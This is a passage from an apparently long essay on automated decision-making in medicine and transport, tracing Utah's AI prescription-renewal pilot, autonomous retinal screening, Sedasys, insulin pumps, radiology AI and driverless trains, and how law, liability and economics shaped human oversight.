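The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor saw only the disputed cases, so that review could only raise the rate. A second review of the approved renewals might have found some that the first doctor should have questioned. Both doctors also judged the information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed a question it failed to ask.

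The press accounts do not give the number of cases, so the published percentages are hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and since the pilot was still in phase one, it probably covered fewer than 250 patients.

Even so, the reviewers seem to have checked the recommendations rather than approving them automatically, since they questioned about one recommended renewal in eleven. It is less clear that their questions helped patients, because the second doctor usually thought the extra information unnecessary. If 3% of renewals were unsound, 1,000 AI approvals in phase three would include 30 unsound ones, and checking a 10% sample would find about three.

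After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to analyse the cases in which its AI and its doctors disagreed, and reported "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and it later began an independent review of the cases.

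### Who pays for a mistake

Doctronic, which charges $4 for a prescription renewal, told reporters that it had bought malpractice insurance holding its AI to the same standard as a doctor. But the terms of service on its website stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

The waiver covers only enforcement by the state, so patients keep their right to sue. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar who wrote the *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, found it unclear how far Doctronic would be liable for injuries caused by its AI. In May the office proposed that the company delete the malpractice disclaimer and stop applying the damages cap to renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

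So a company could, at least on paper, take on the liability that had tied prescribing to a person. No court appears to have tested the arrangement.

### The licensing board's objection

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, made up mostly of doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter of 20 April, it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because the doctor has to look for side effects and new interactions and decide whether the drug still works. Without that review, it wrote, patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

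The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They noted that 11 of the 14 board members had signed, and complained that the board should have acted in a public meeting. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory. Although the board appeared to control medical practice, it had no power to stop the plan.

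The board describes how careful doctors would like to handle refills, while the office's account of doctors clearing queues may be closer to what happens with many of them. If both are accurate, the AI could ask more questions than a hurried doctor and still do worse than a good one. Mello's commentary raises a further concern, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and often find other problems during those visits.

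Critics also objected that the AI works without the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, but usually not laboratory results or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. In its May memo, the office considered requiring either access to the record or a free video visit before renewal. It recommended instead that Doctronic only encourage patients to choose one, and note their reasons if they declined. About a fifth of Utah adults have no regular primary-care provider, and a strict requirement might shut out the people the service was meant to help.

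The office's other argument, that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most, was weaker. In the same memo, the office gives kidney tests for people taking metformin, which is on the list, as an example of what a full record adds. It also proposes requiring recent laboratory results for several blood thinners on the list and removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from it.

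The board did gain some influence. The state set up a joint working group with it, and by November had dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list. In a letter to the board's chair, Carney and Tipton of the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

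The state went ahead with other companies anyway. It approved a second refill pilot, run by Legion, for psychiatric drugs. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, which the state announced on 5 October 2026. One renews prescriptions, one plans physical therapy for pelvic-floor problems, and one, run by Nolla Health, lets an AI issue first-time prescriptions for acne. Less than a year earlier, the state had signed an agreement that barred Doctronic's AI from starting any new treatment.

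The risks of Nolla's acne app are low. It scores a patient's acne from photographs and chooses among eight creams and gels, some of which are already sold without a prescription. Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and review the next 400 patients' prescriptions once a week, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). After that, they check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Nolla met with the licensing board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

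Nolla's AI must also agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and must never miss a case in which a patient should not have the drug. Doctronic's agreement has neither requirement, although it names how often its AI matches doctors as a benchmark. Doctronic would have failed Nolla's 95% threshold on the first doctor's judgement (91%) but passed it if a second doctor could overrule the first (97%). Whoever defines "agreement" therefore has a lot of influence over when the AI can prescribe without a doctor's approval.

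KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has also made agreements with two larger institutions, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test AI tools. An Intermountain executive expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. A shortage of doctors strengthens Gwern's argument about the slowest step in a process, because patients may wait weeks for an appointment while the AI takes minutes.

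### The federal position

Utah could suspend only its own rules, so Doctronic must still meet the federal requirement for a licensed practitioner. It is doubtful that putting a clinician's name on a renewal would meet that requirement once nobody reviews the case beforehand. The question has had no practical consequence so far. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Politico that the program fell outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By July the agency had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

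The FDA could still change its position, since it regulates some medical software as devices. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, thought it might defer to the state, as it had on medical marijuana, or might later require authorisation.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI system count as a licensed practitioner if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug involved and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the system. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill in January 2025, after a similar attempt in 2023, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. It does not appear to have reached a vote, and it will expire with this Congress in January 2027.

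The bill would require more than the Utah pilot does, though it sounds more radical. Doctronic operates in Utah under a temporary promise of non-enforcement. No statute makes its AI a prescriber, and the FDA had taken no position on the system when it launched.

### Repeat prescriptions in England

England has faced the same shortage of doctors' time and has mostly responded by giving more authority to people. Since 2006, specially trained nurses and pharmacists in Britain have been able to prescribe most medicines within their competence. Pharmacists who qualify from 2026 under reformed training can prescribe as soon as they register. In England, a family doctor can also authorise up to a year of repeat supplies at once. The pharmacist hands them out in instalments, after asking each time whether anything has changed.

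This removes many of the approvals that Doctronic wants to automate, but a person still asks the questions. Britain appears to have no counterpart to Utah's waiver. The comparison shows that a shortage of doctors need not lead to AI prescribing, though it does not show that England's approach is safer.

### Safety, professional interest or liability

The prescribing rule did not rest mainly on safety evidence. Lawmakers wrote it before there was a machine to test, and nobody changed it when MYCIN did well. Utah also suspended the rule without waiting for strong evidence. The results Doctronic submitted came from its own study of urgent care, a different task.

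Doctors' professional interest helped keep prescribing decisions with people, but its effect depended on licensing. Doctors could not keep nurses and pharmacists from prescribing, because a legislature can have another group of people trained, examined and licensed. It had no equivalent procedure for software. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has proposed licensing standards for medical AI. Doctronic also has a financial interest, because it profits if its AI proves reliable, and it employed the doctors who judged the AI.

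Liability seems to have been a weaker barrier than many people assumed. An insurer agreed to cover the AI, and the state left patients free to sue. People would judge the pilot very differently after a death and a large verdict, but that is less likely to happen soon because the pilot's drugs are low-risk.

The licence requirement was the strongest barrier, but Utah waived it quickly. The state created the office in 2024, signed the agreement in October 2025 and announced the live service on 6 January 2026. Lawmakers had voted for a general power to waive rules, so they never had to vote on whether an AI should prescribe. The waiver was also easy to grant because it was temporary, covered drugs that patients already took, and let the state cancel at any time, whereas a decision to automate nuclear launch would have no such limits.

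The law changed much faster than the practice. In the summer of 2026, Doctronic was still in phase one, with a doctor approving every renewal. Its original term ended in late October, and the state does not appear to have announced an extension or a move to phase two. Routine renewals therefore fit the coupling claim only in part. Officials made it legal to remove the doctor soon after software could conduct the interview that MYCIN had left to a doctor at a keyboard, but they had not yet shown that they were willing to do it.

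## Medical devices that were allowed to decide alone

Utah had to set a law aside before software could renew a prescription. Makers of medical devices have a more established route. If the FDA authorises a device to work without a doctor checking each result, the maker can sell it across the country. The agency first gave a diagnostic AI this kind of authorisation in 2018. If the law were the main thing keeping doctors involved in such decisions, their involvement should have ended soon after each approval.

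### A retinal exam without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called *diabetic retinopathy*, often causes no symptoms until it threatens a person's sight. Treatment works best when it starts early, but fewer than half of American patients have the recommended eye exams. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets patients have the exam at the primary-care clinic they already visit.

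A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks that the photographs are sharp and show the right area, and prompts the staff member to retake them if not. Others look for signs of disease, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and a final algorithm combines the findings. The system then recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018), without a specialist looking at the photographs first.

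Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. Michael Abràmoff had founded the company that makes it. Ordinary clinic staff ran the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers also took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and an independent centre in Wisconsin graded them. The 819 patients with complete results divided as follows:

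| Independent grading | AI: see a specialist | AI: repeat in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or no disease | 65 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the system caught 87.2% of diseased patients (its sensitivity), against a target of 85%, and cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity), against a target of 82.5%. It met the sensitivity target only narrowly, with a margin of error that ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. About 4% of the patients whose result was to wait a year had more than mild disease. The system caught everyone with the more advanced stages of vessel damage, but missed three of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

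In earlier studies that used the same grading standard, ophthalmologists caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, so the system probably matches them on this task, although nobody compared them directly in the trial. Ophthalmologists also look for other diseases. Eleven patients had a sign of possible glaucoma, and the system, which checks for only one disease, referred five of them.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, making it the first medical AI allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. It remains a prescription device under the FDA's order, so patients cannot buy the test themselves.

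### The maker accepts liability

If IDx-DR misses a case of retinopathy, no specialist has made the mistake, so a clinic might fear that an injured patient would sue it instead. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, therefore carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by its algorithm's errors, as Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The promise applies only if the clinic followed the FDA's label, which requires an adult patient, no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and good photographs. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional.

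The company can probably afford this promise because most of its system's errors do limited harm. A false alarm leads to an ordinary eye exam, and many missed patients would still be treatable a year later. A company that made the same promise about missed brain haemorrhages would face far larger claims. The IDx-DR arrangement shows that a maker can take on a doctor's liability, but it may not work for more dangerous decisions.

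Clinics also needed a way to charge for the test. American doctors bill insurers using standard numbered codes, and a code for a retinal exam analysed without a specialist took effect only in 2021. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, set a national price of around $45 for it the following year.

The test then had approval, payment and a maker willing to accept liability, yet few patients received it. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) searched billions of American insurance claims and found about 15,000 for autonomous retinal exams up to the middle of 2023. More than thirty million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, so this was roughly one test for every 2,000 of them. The claims database was incomplete, but even ten times as many tests would have reached very few patients. The maker has since reported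 that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, but that figure is weak evidence of how often each clinic uses it.

Cost may explain part of this. A clinic that spent, say, $15,000 on a camera would need about 333 exams at $45 to recover that money, even before paying someone to take the photographs. Almost a quarter of the trial's patients also needed drops to widen their pupils, which takes time in a short visit. The maker has tested a version with a cheaper handheld camera, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Competitors evidently still see a market. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reported three trials of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

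### Sedasys

Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys gave the sedative propofol to healthy adults during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper gut. Too much propofol can stop a patient's breathing, and the drug's label limits its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. Sedasys was meant to let a team without an anaesthetist use the drug.

FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) explains how the machine worked. A clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight and delivered it over three minutes. It then monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset, since a slow response suggests deeper sedation. If the patient's oxygen level fell to a first threshold, the machine paused the drug and later resumed it at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or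 oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. The machine could reduce or stop the dose by itself, but only a person could raise it above the chosen rate.

The FDA's advisers supported Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted sedation system, in 2009 on the condition that a three-person team be present, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J’s Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*. The FDA still rejected the device in 2010. The American Society of Anesthesiologists welcomed the rejection. It had objected that there was too little safety data and that the machine was limited in what it could measure, according to Becker's ASC Review's *ASA Responds to FDA’s Rejection of Johnson & Johnson’s Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

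When the FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013, it required an anaesthesia professional to be on site and immediately available. In the pivotal trial, colonoscopy patients spent less time short of oxygen with Sedasys than with the usual sedatives given by a nurse. But some patients became more deeply sedated than intended, and the trial did not compare Sedasys with an anaesthetist giving propofol, so it did not show whether the machine could match the person it might replace.

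Unusually, the agency also specified what evidence could remove that person. One study would follow 866 patients and check whether staff responded to every alarm. A single confirmed failure could keep the restriction in place. Another would follow 7,430 patients and count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue one, to show with 99% confidence that this happened in no more than one case in 1,000. The study would fail at the second rescue, which would raise the upper bound from about 0.9 to 1.1 per 1,000. The agency put the burden of proof on the company but set a standard it could realistically meet. By comparison, airlines would need 30 million flights to prove in the same way that a smaller crew is safe.

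Johnson & Johnson withdrew the machine in March 2016, apparently with the restriction still in force. Sales had been poor, and doctors and nurses had resisted the machine, according to MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016). The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* blames a lack of demand, which it attributes to the anaesthetists' opposition and the small number of permitted procedures. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* notes that the company was also restructuring its device business. In 2015 the company had recalled the machine because some disinfectants damaged the plastic of its control unit, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*.

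The most convincing explanation is that Sedasys saved its buyers too little. Clinics still had to have an anaesthetist in the building, so they could save money only by employing fewer anaesthetists. Anaesthetists also often bill insurers separately, so a clinic could pay for the machine while the insurer kept much of the saving. Professional opposition probably contributed by strengthening the case for the on-site rule, but the episodes of deep sedation gave the FDA its own reason for the rule.

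### Insulin pumps that adjust themselves

Automated insulin delivery has become routine, even though it gives a machine more freedom with a dangerous drug than Sedasys had. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin damages the body over time and can cause a crisis within hours, while too much can cause unconsciousness or death. Patients used to calculate each dose themselves from finger-prick tests.

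An automated insulin system has a sensor under the skin, a pump and an algorithm. The sensor takes a reading about every five minutes. Tandem's Control-IQ, a widely used system, predicts the patient's blood sugar 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the insulin without anyone's approval. It reduces the flow if the prediction is low and stops it if the prediction falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre. It increases the flow if the prediction is above 160, and can add an extra dose, at most once an hour, if the prediction is above 180.

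A clinician prescribes the insulin and helps choose the algorithm's starting settings, including the normal flow of insulin and how strongly the patient responds to a dose. The pump also has limits on how much it may deliver. The patient enters meals into the pump, because insulin under the skin acts too slowly for the pump to wait until blood sugar rises. The patient can also switch off the automation at any time. People make the important choices in advance, much as a ship's commander does when setting doctrines for Aegis.

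The FDA approved the first automated insulin delivery system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. In a randomised trial of another system, Control-IQ, that Sue Brown and colleagues published in 2019, 168 people used either the automated system or an ordinary pump with a sensor for six months. The automated group's time with blood sugar in the healthy range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group stayed at 59%. The difference was more than two and a half hours a day. The American Diabetes Association now recommends automated delivery as the preferred way to give insulin for type 1 diabetes.

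Automated insulin delivery gained acceptance partly because it took over a chore from patients rather than paid work from a profession. Doctors had let patients choose their own doses for decades, and no doctor or patient could adjust the dose every five minutes through the night. Some patients wanted automation so much that, from 2015, they built their own systems with published code and pumps that the makers had never approved for this use. Insurers already paid for pumps and sensors.

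Safety alone doesn't explain why insulin pumps succeeded and Sedasys failed. A pump can raise the dose by itself, and it works at home while the patient sleeps. Pumps have also had serious faults. In 2024 Tandem recalled a phone app that drained pump batteries, after reports of 224 injuries, and patients kept using its pumps. But regulators had some reason to treat the two devices differently. An overdose of propofol can stop breathing within minutes, while a pump usually has longer to react to falling blood sugar.

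Later insulin-dosing systems need fewer human settings. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts from the patient's weight and works out its other settings during use. Instead of counting carbohydrates, patients describe a meal as usual-sized, smaller or larger. People still decide whether to use the system and what its target should be, but they have handed over to it some of the judgements that limited earlier systems.

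### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction about machines from his advice about training. Hinton has since clarified that he was speaking only about analysing images.

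The advice to stop training radiologists turned out to be bad. The number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Hospitals still can't find enough of them. Because training takes five or six years after medical school, stopping it in 2016 would have made today's shortage worse.

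By 2017, a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, though only on a benchmark. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) counts 1,094 radiology authorisations up to the end of 2025. But Mousa reports that most models look for a single finding in one type of scan, and that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital. One radiologist told her of a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

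Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time on it, and the rest on work such as supervising scans and advising other doctors. Even if a machine read every scan instantly, by Amdahl's law the same staff could do at most 1.56 times as much work (1/0.64). Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would have used up almost half of that gain. The possible gain is larger for radiologists who work from home and read scans nearly all day.

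### What happened when AI read mammograms

Early software for mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer, marked suspicious areas for a radiologist to inspect. It did well in trials but badly in clinics. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare soon paid radiologists an extra $7 for each mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they used it on about 74% of American mammograms. Researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer.

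Automation bias was probably one cause. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists using the software caught barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without it caught 68%. Many who used the software seem to have treated unmarked films as normal.

Newer systems have much better evidence. In the German PRAIM study of about 460,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, without calling back more women for further tests, according to Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Radiologen?*. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed. But in a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists using AI also found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 against 5.0) and did 44% fewer readings.

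Radiologists still read every mammogram in both studies. In September 2026 Vara, the Berlin company behind the German system, announced European certification for its AI to report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the company's headline study tested a different way of using the system.

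Vara's certificate also covers software that monitors each clinic and returns it to full human reading if the equipment or the AI's performance changes too much. Vara presents this as the continuous human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require. But nobody reads the mammograms the AI clears, and people who watch a clinic's statistics can't stop a report they never see. Monitoring will also be slow to catch missed cancers, which may not come to light until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening, often two years later.

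### Limits of capability and limits of law

American hospitals have strong legal and financial reasons to keep the radiologist. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Autonomous software must also meet a higher FDA standard than software that assists a doctor, including evidence that it will reject images it can't handle. Some malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, because one fault could injure many patients. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these protections make radiology a poor guide to other work. The essay reviews ten AI products for radiology and finds none that patients could legally use by themselves. A reader objected that regulators may forbid such use because the products don't work well enough.

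Europe offers a partial test of the two explanations, law and capability. In 2022 regulators there cleared ChestLink, a program that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. Its maker, Oxipit, said it could automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting (Fischer 2022, *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*). Danish researchers found that it confidently identified only 28% of the normal X-rays in their sample, or 7.8% of all the X-rays (AuntMinnie, *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). So even where the law allowed the program to work alone, radiologists would have had to read the other 92%. The program could report a larger share in a clinic with healthier patients, and newer software may do better, but in this case capability was clearly a limit as well as the law.

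In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said he was ready to replace many radiologists with software once regulation allowed it (Radiology Business, *CEO of America's largest public hospital system*). Los Angeles County's head of radiology called the idea unrealistic, and doctors at Katz's hospitals objected through their union, Doctors Council (2026). Katz's remark suggests that the rules are holding back at least some automation, but his hospitals would save money on radiologists' pay, and he may overestimate the software.

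Software can also take over much of the work while a doctor keeps the final signature. In June 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not an approval, to a program from the company Aidoc that drafts reports on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). A radiologist who checks hundreds of mostly correct drafts may start to miss the wrong ones. Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI Will Reshape Radiology* also raises this problem. The radiologist's control could become nominal and still satisfy Medicare's payment rule.

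### What approval changes

A regulator's approval lets a company sell a device for a stated use, but it doesn't oblige anyone to buy the device, pay for its results or insure them. When no doctor has read the images, Medicare pays for a retinal exam but not for a chest X-ray, so the difference comes from its payment rules rather than a general objection to machines.

The approvals were also narrow, covering healthy adults, patients with no earlier diagnosis, or scans that were clearly normal. This let regulators examine one decision closely but left people to handle all the other cases. A hospital that needs a radiologist for most of its X-rays saves less by automating the rest, so a narrow approval weakens the economic argument for using the device.

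How much a device could do alone was a poor guide to its success. The early mammogram software made no decisions, and it spread quickly because radiologists earned more by using it. Insulin pumps make many decisions on their own and spread because patients wanted them. Sedasys, which threatened the income of a profession whose members still had to be on site, did not spread. These few examples differ in other ways, but they suggest that a device spreads more easily when the people who must cooperate with it also benefit.

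IDx-DR and the insulin pumps fit the coupling claim, since regulators granted them autonomy after trials had shown what they could do. The slow uptake of IDx-DR is not evidence of a cap, because no rule kept the decision with a person. Low demand, missing billing codes and insurers' exclusions can delay automation for years, but they give weaker protection than a law, because an insurer can drop an exclusion when it renews a policy, without a vote in the legislature.

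## Trains, lifts and driverless taxis

Computers have driven the trains on London's Victoria line since it opened in 1968, but every train still has an operator in the cab. In Lille, in northern France, metro trains have run with no staff aboard since 1983, so a lack of technology can't be the only reason London still has operators. In several other transport cases, organisations could also buy much the same machines but made different choices about people's role.

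### Grades of train automation

An international standard sorts trains into grades of automation by how much they depend on staff. In *What is GoA?*, the transport blogger CLondoner92 (2026) lists the London lines that run at grades 2 and 3 and finds none at grade 4.

| Grade | Who or what drives | Staff aboard | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A driver, with equipment that brakes if the train passes a stop signal | Driver | Many main-line trains |
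| 2 | The train, between stations | Operator who starts it and watches the track | Victoria line |
| 3 | The train | Attendant who works the doors and handles emergencies | Docklands Light Railway (DLR), London |
| 4 | The train | None needed | Lille; Paris line 1 |

On the Victoria line, the train leaves a station only after the operator closes the doors and presses two buttons. It then accelerates, keeps its distance from the train ahead and stops at the next platform automatically, while the operator supervises. At grade 4, the highest grade of train automation, staff in a control room supervise the whole line.

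The latest worldwide count is in *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), from UITP, the international association of public transport. At the end of 2023, 60 urban areas had at least one grade 4 line, up from 13 in 2000. Grade 4 lines covered 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro network, and made up about 116 of its 831 lines (14%). UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 km in 2018 and predicted that the total would triple by 2023 if projects kept to schedule, but it only slightly more than doubled. Driverless operation is increasingly the normal choice for new lines, according to *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* by RATP Dev, which runs such lines and so has a commercial interest in them.

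### Why the Tube still has drivers

In 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, said that driverless trains should be a condition of future funding for Transport for London (TfL), according to the BBC's *No driverless Tubes, London mayor says*. The pandemic had emptied the trains and TfL needed the money, so the government had unusual leverage.

TfL's business case, leaked to the drivers' union Aslef that autumn, estimated that converting the network would cost more than £7 billion. Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'* gives a net cost of £5.6 billion after extra revenue and lower running costs, so these benefits would repay only about a fifth of the investment.

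Much of that cost is in the platforms. With no driver watching the track, something else has to keep people off it, and TfL considered platform doors essential. TfL's *Platform Edge Doors* estimates that they would cost £371 million on the Central line, including £145 million for the doors themselves, at 107 platforms, and £181 million to level and strengthen the platforms to carry them. Other cities use sensors that detect people on the track instead of doors. Vancouver's driverless trains have relied on them since the 1980s, and Nuremberg used a similar system when it converted an existing line in 2010.

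Tunnels are harder to change. *Driverless Trains on London Underground* (Hawkins, 2020), a summary of the leaked case, explains that London's deep lines run through narrow single tunnels without walkways, some with long distances between stations. Paris line 1 has shallow tunnels with two tracks and stations close together. Passengers on a stranded Tube train might need someone to lead them out, and staff also have to deal with the gaps at curved platforms. TfL therefore expected to need an attendant on board, less qualified than a driver, which would cancel most of the saving on staff. According to CLondoner92, English fire regulations also require at least two trained people at every underground station, but nobody on the train.

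Driverless trains would not be faster. TfL expected them to stop for longer at stations, because they would have to wait for platform doors to close and gap fillers to retract. Gwern's argument about the slowest step in a process barely applies here, since the driver isn't the slowest step.

Union opposition probably raised the cost of conversion in London, but it can't be the whole explanation. In 2014 Aslef vowed to "go to war" over driverless trains. But Paris also has powerful transport unions, and its line 1, which opened in 1900, was fully driverless by the end of 2012. The operator offered its drivers other work, and Hawkins gives the payback period as 15 years. London also has a large network on which to redeploy drivers.

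Strikes can still shut down driverless railways. The DLR has never had drivers in cabs, yet strikes closed it completely in 2023 and 2025 because its trains can't run without attendants.

New lines are easier to automate, because engineers can design the platforms and tunnels for driverless trains and no existing drivers would lose their jobs. Being separate from other railways seems to matter as much as being new. The Elizabeth line opened in 2022 with platform doors in its new central tunnels, but it still has drivers because its trains continue onto the main-line railway, which lacks the necessary equipment (Enfield Dispatch's *Driverless tube trains ruled out by City Hall*).

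London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, has since ended the work on driverless Tube trains. He thinks the practical time to convert a line is when it gets new trains, signals and platform doors together, according to CiTTi Magazine's *TfL’s driverless train plans shelved*. Such opportunities are rare because Tube trains often last forty years or more. In 2014 a long-term plan for London proposed full automation of the Central and Piccadilly lines, but TfL then ordered new Piccadilly trains with driver's cabs.

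### Ore trains and the American crew rule

In the Pilbara region of Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto has run iron-ore trains without anyone aboard since 2018. The trains are about 2.4 km long and carry about 28,000 tonnes each. Controllers supervise them from Perth, about 1,500 km away. Rio Tinto owns the mines, the track and the trains, and most of the route is almost uninhabited. Before the trains ran without crews, the company paid to drive crews long distances through the desert to change shifts.

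American freight railways have moved in the same direction more slowly. The average crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, an engineer and a conductor. The engineer drives, and the conductor manages the train and deals with problems such as mechanical faults. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued a rule making two the default minimum.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) rule requiring two-person train crews allows exceptions, which the Eleventh Circuit describes in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Small and medium-sized railways can use one-person crews by notifying the agency, provided that they carry no hazardous materials or were already running trains with one-person crews. The largest railways need the FRA's approval, and must submit a risk assessment showing that one person would be "as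 safe or safer than" two.

In 2019 the FRA had dropped a similar proposal because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. An appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, partly because the agency had not answered the safety concerns people raised. When the FRA issued the 2024 rule, it still had no accident statistics showing that two-person crews are safer. It cited longer trains and a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. But most of those trains already had at least two people aboard, so the rise is weak evidence about one-person crews. The FRA's better arguments were that a lone engineer who falls ill has no backup, and that only a second crew member can do certain jobs effectively, such as applying hand brakes.

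A disaster in Canada had prompted American regulators to look at crew size. In July 2013 a parked oil train rolled into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. Its only crew member had left it for the night with too few hand brakes applied. Canadian investigators could not determine whether a second person would have prevented the accident.

Railways and their trade groups challenged the American rule, and on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld it two to one. The majority held that the law doesn't limit agencies to acting on "gold-standard quantitative data". The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objects that one-person crews have a safe record and that no substantial data support the rule. BLET, the engineers' union, praised the Trump administration for defending a rule its predecessor wrote.

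According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the court also discounted the railways' estimate of their labour costs, partly because the FRA might yet approve one-person crews. The rule could therefore delay such crews for a long or short time, depending on how the agency applies its own test. The rule does not settle whether a machine could replace the engineer, because the dispute was about the second crew member. In much of Europe, one driver already runs a freight train alone.

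### Lifts and the strike of 1945

Lifts are a popular example of a technology delayed by public distrust. By about 1900, passengers in some buildings could work a lift by pressing a button. Steve Henn, in a 2015 report for the American broadcaster NPR, told the usual story that people were afraid to ride without an operator, so buildings kept operators for another half-century. Then New York's operators went on strike in September 1945, and landlords decided to do without them.

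The strike was serious. About 15,000 operators, doormen and other building workers walked out for most of a week, and many people could not reach offices on high floors. But the early automatic lifts were less capable than the first half of the story implies. A simple push-button lift answered one call at a time and took no others until it had finished. This was fine in a small block of flats but unworkable in a skyscraper during the morning rush.

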